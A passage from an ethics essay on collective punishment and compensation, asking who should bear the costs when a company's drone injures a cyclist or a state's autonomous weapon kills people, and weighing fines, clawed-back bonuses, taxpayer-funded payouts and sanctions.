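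This is a fair reply to someone who rejects all collective punishment, but it doesn't justify every fine. If two sentences would work equally well, a judge should prefer the one that harms the prisoner's children less. Similarly, a court or regulator with the necessary powers could take back the bonuses of those who approved the release, ground the drones in high winds and make the company pay for independent tests. These measures would put more of the burden on the people who had control than a fine would, and do more to prevent another crash. A fine may still be necessary, because a company that never loses money over unsafe products has little reason to stop selling them.

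Compensation is easier to justify than a fine because the people who pay it don't have to deserve the loss. Somebody has to bear the cost of the cyclist's injury. The shareholders have a better reason to pay than the cyclist, who made no choice and had nothing to gain, because they chose to invest, would have kept the profits if all had gone well, and can lose only what they put in. The argument is much weaker for employees. A warehouse worker may depend on her wages and have no say in what the company releases, so it would be wrong to fund the compensation by dismissing her while the people who approved the software keep their bonuses.

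The issue is more acute for states because citizens, unlike shareholders, can't sell their stake. If a state with 30 million taxpayers pays €90 million to the families of people killed by its autonomous weapon, each taxpayer contributes €3 on average, including some who marched against buying the weapon. In a democracy, one can say that these opponents had a vote and share the benefits of national defence, but they may reasonably feel that they should not be blamed. In a dictatorship, most people had no say in the decision.

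Even so, the victims' families have a stronger claim to the money than the taxpayers do, and a small tax spreads the loss among people, most of whom can afford it. Paying it doesn't make each citizen guilty. Foreign governments that want to *punish* the state have to be more careful. The sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship to ordinary people, while the rulers who had provoked the sanctions could protect themselves. Freezing the assets of the officials who ordered an attack puts more of the burden on those who controlled it.

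Compensation from public funds can also make officials careless. A minister who buys an unreliable weapon doesn't pay for the damage herself, and she may have left office by the time the state does. The taxpayers who fund the compensation therefore have their own complaint against her and a good reason to demand that she explain the purchase.
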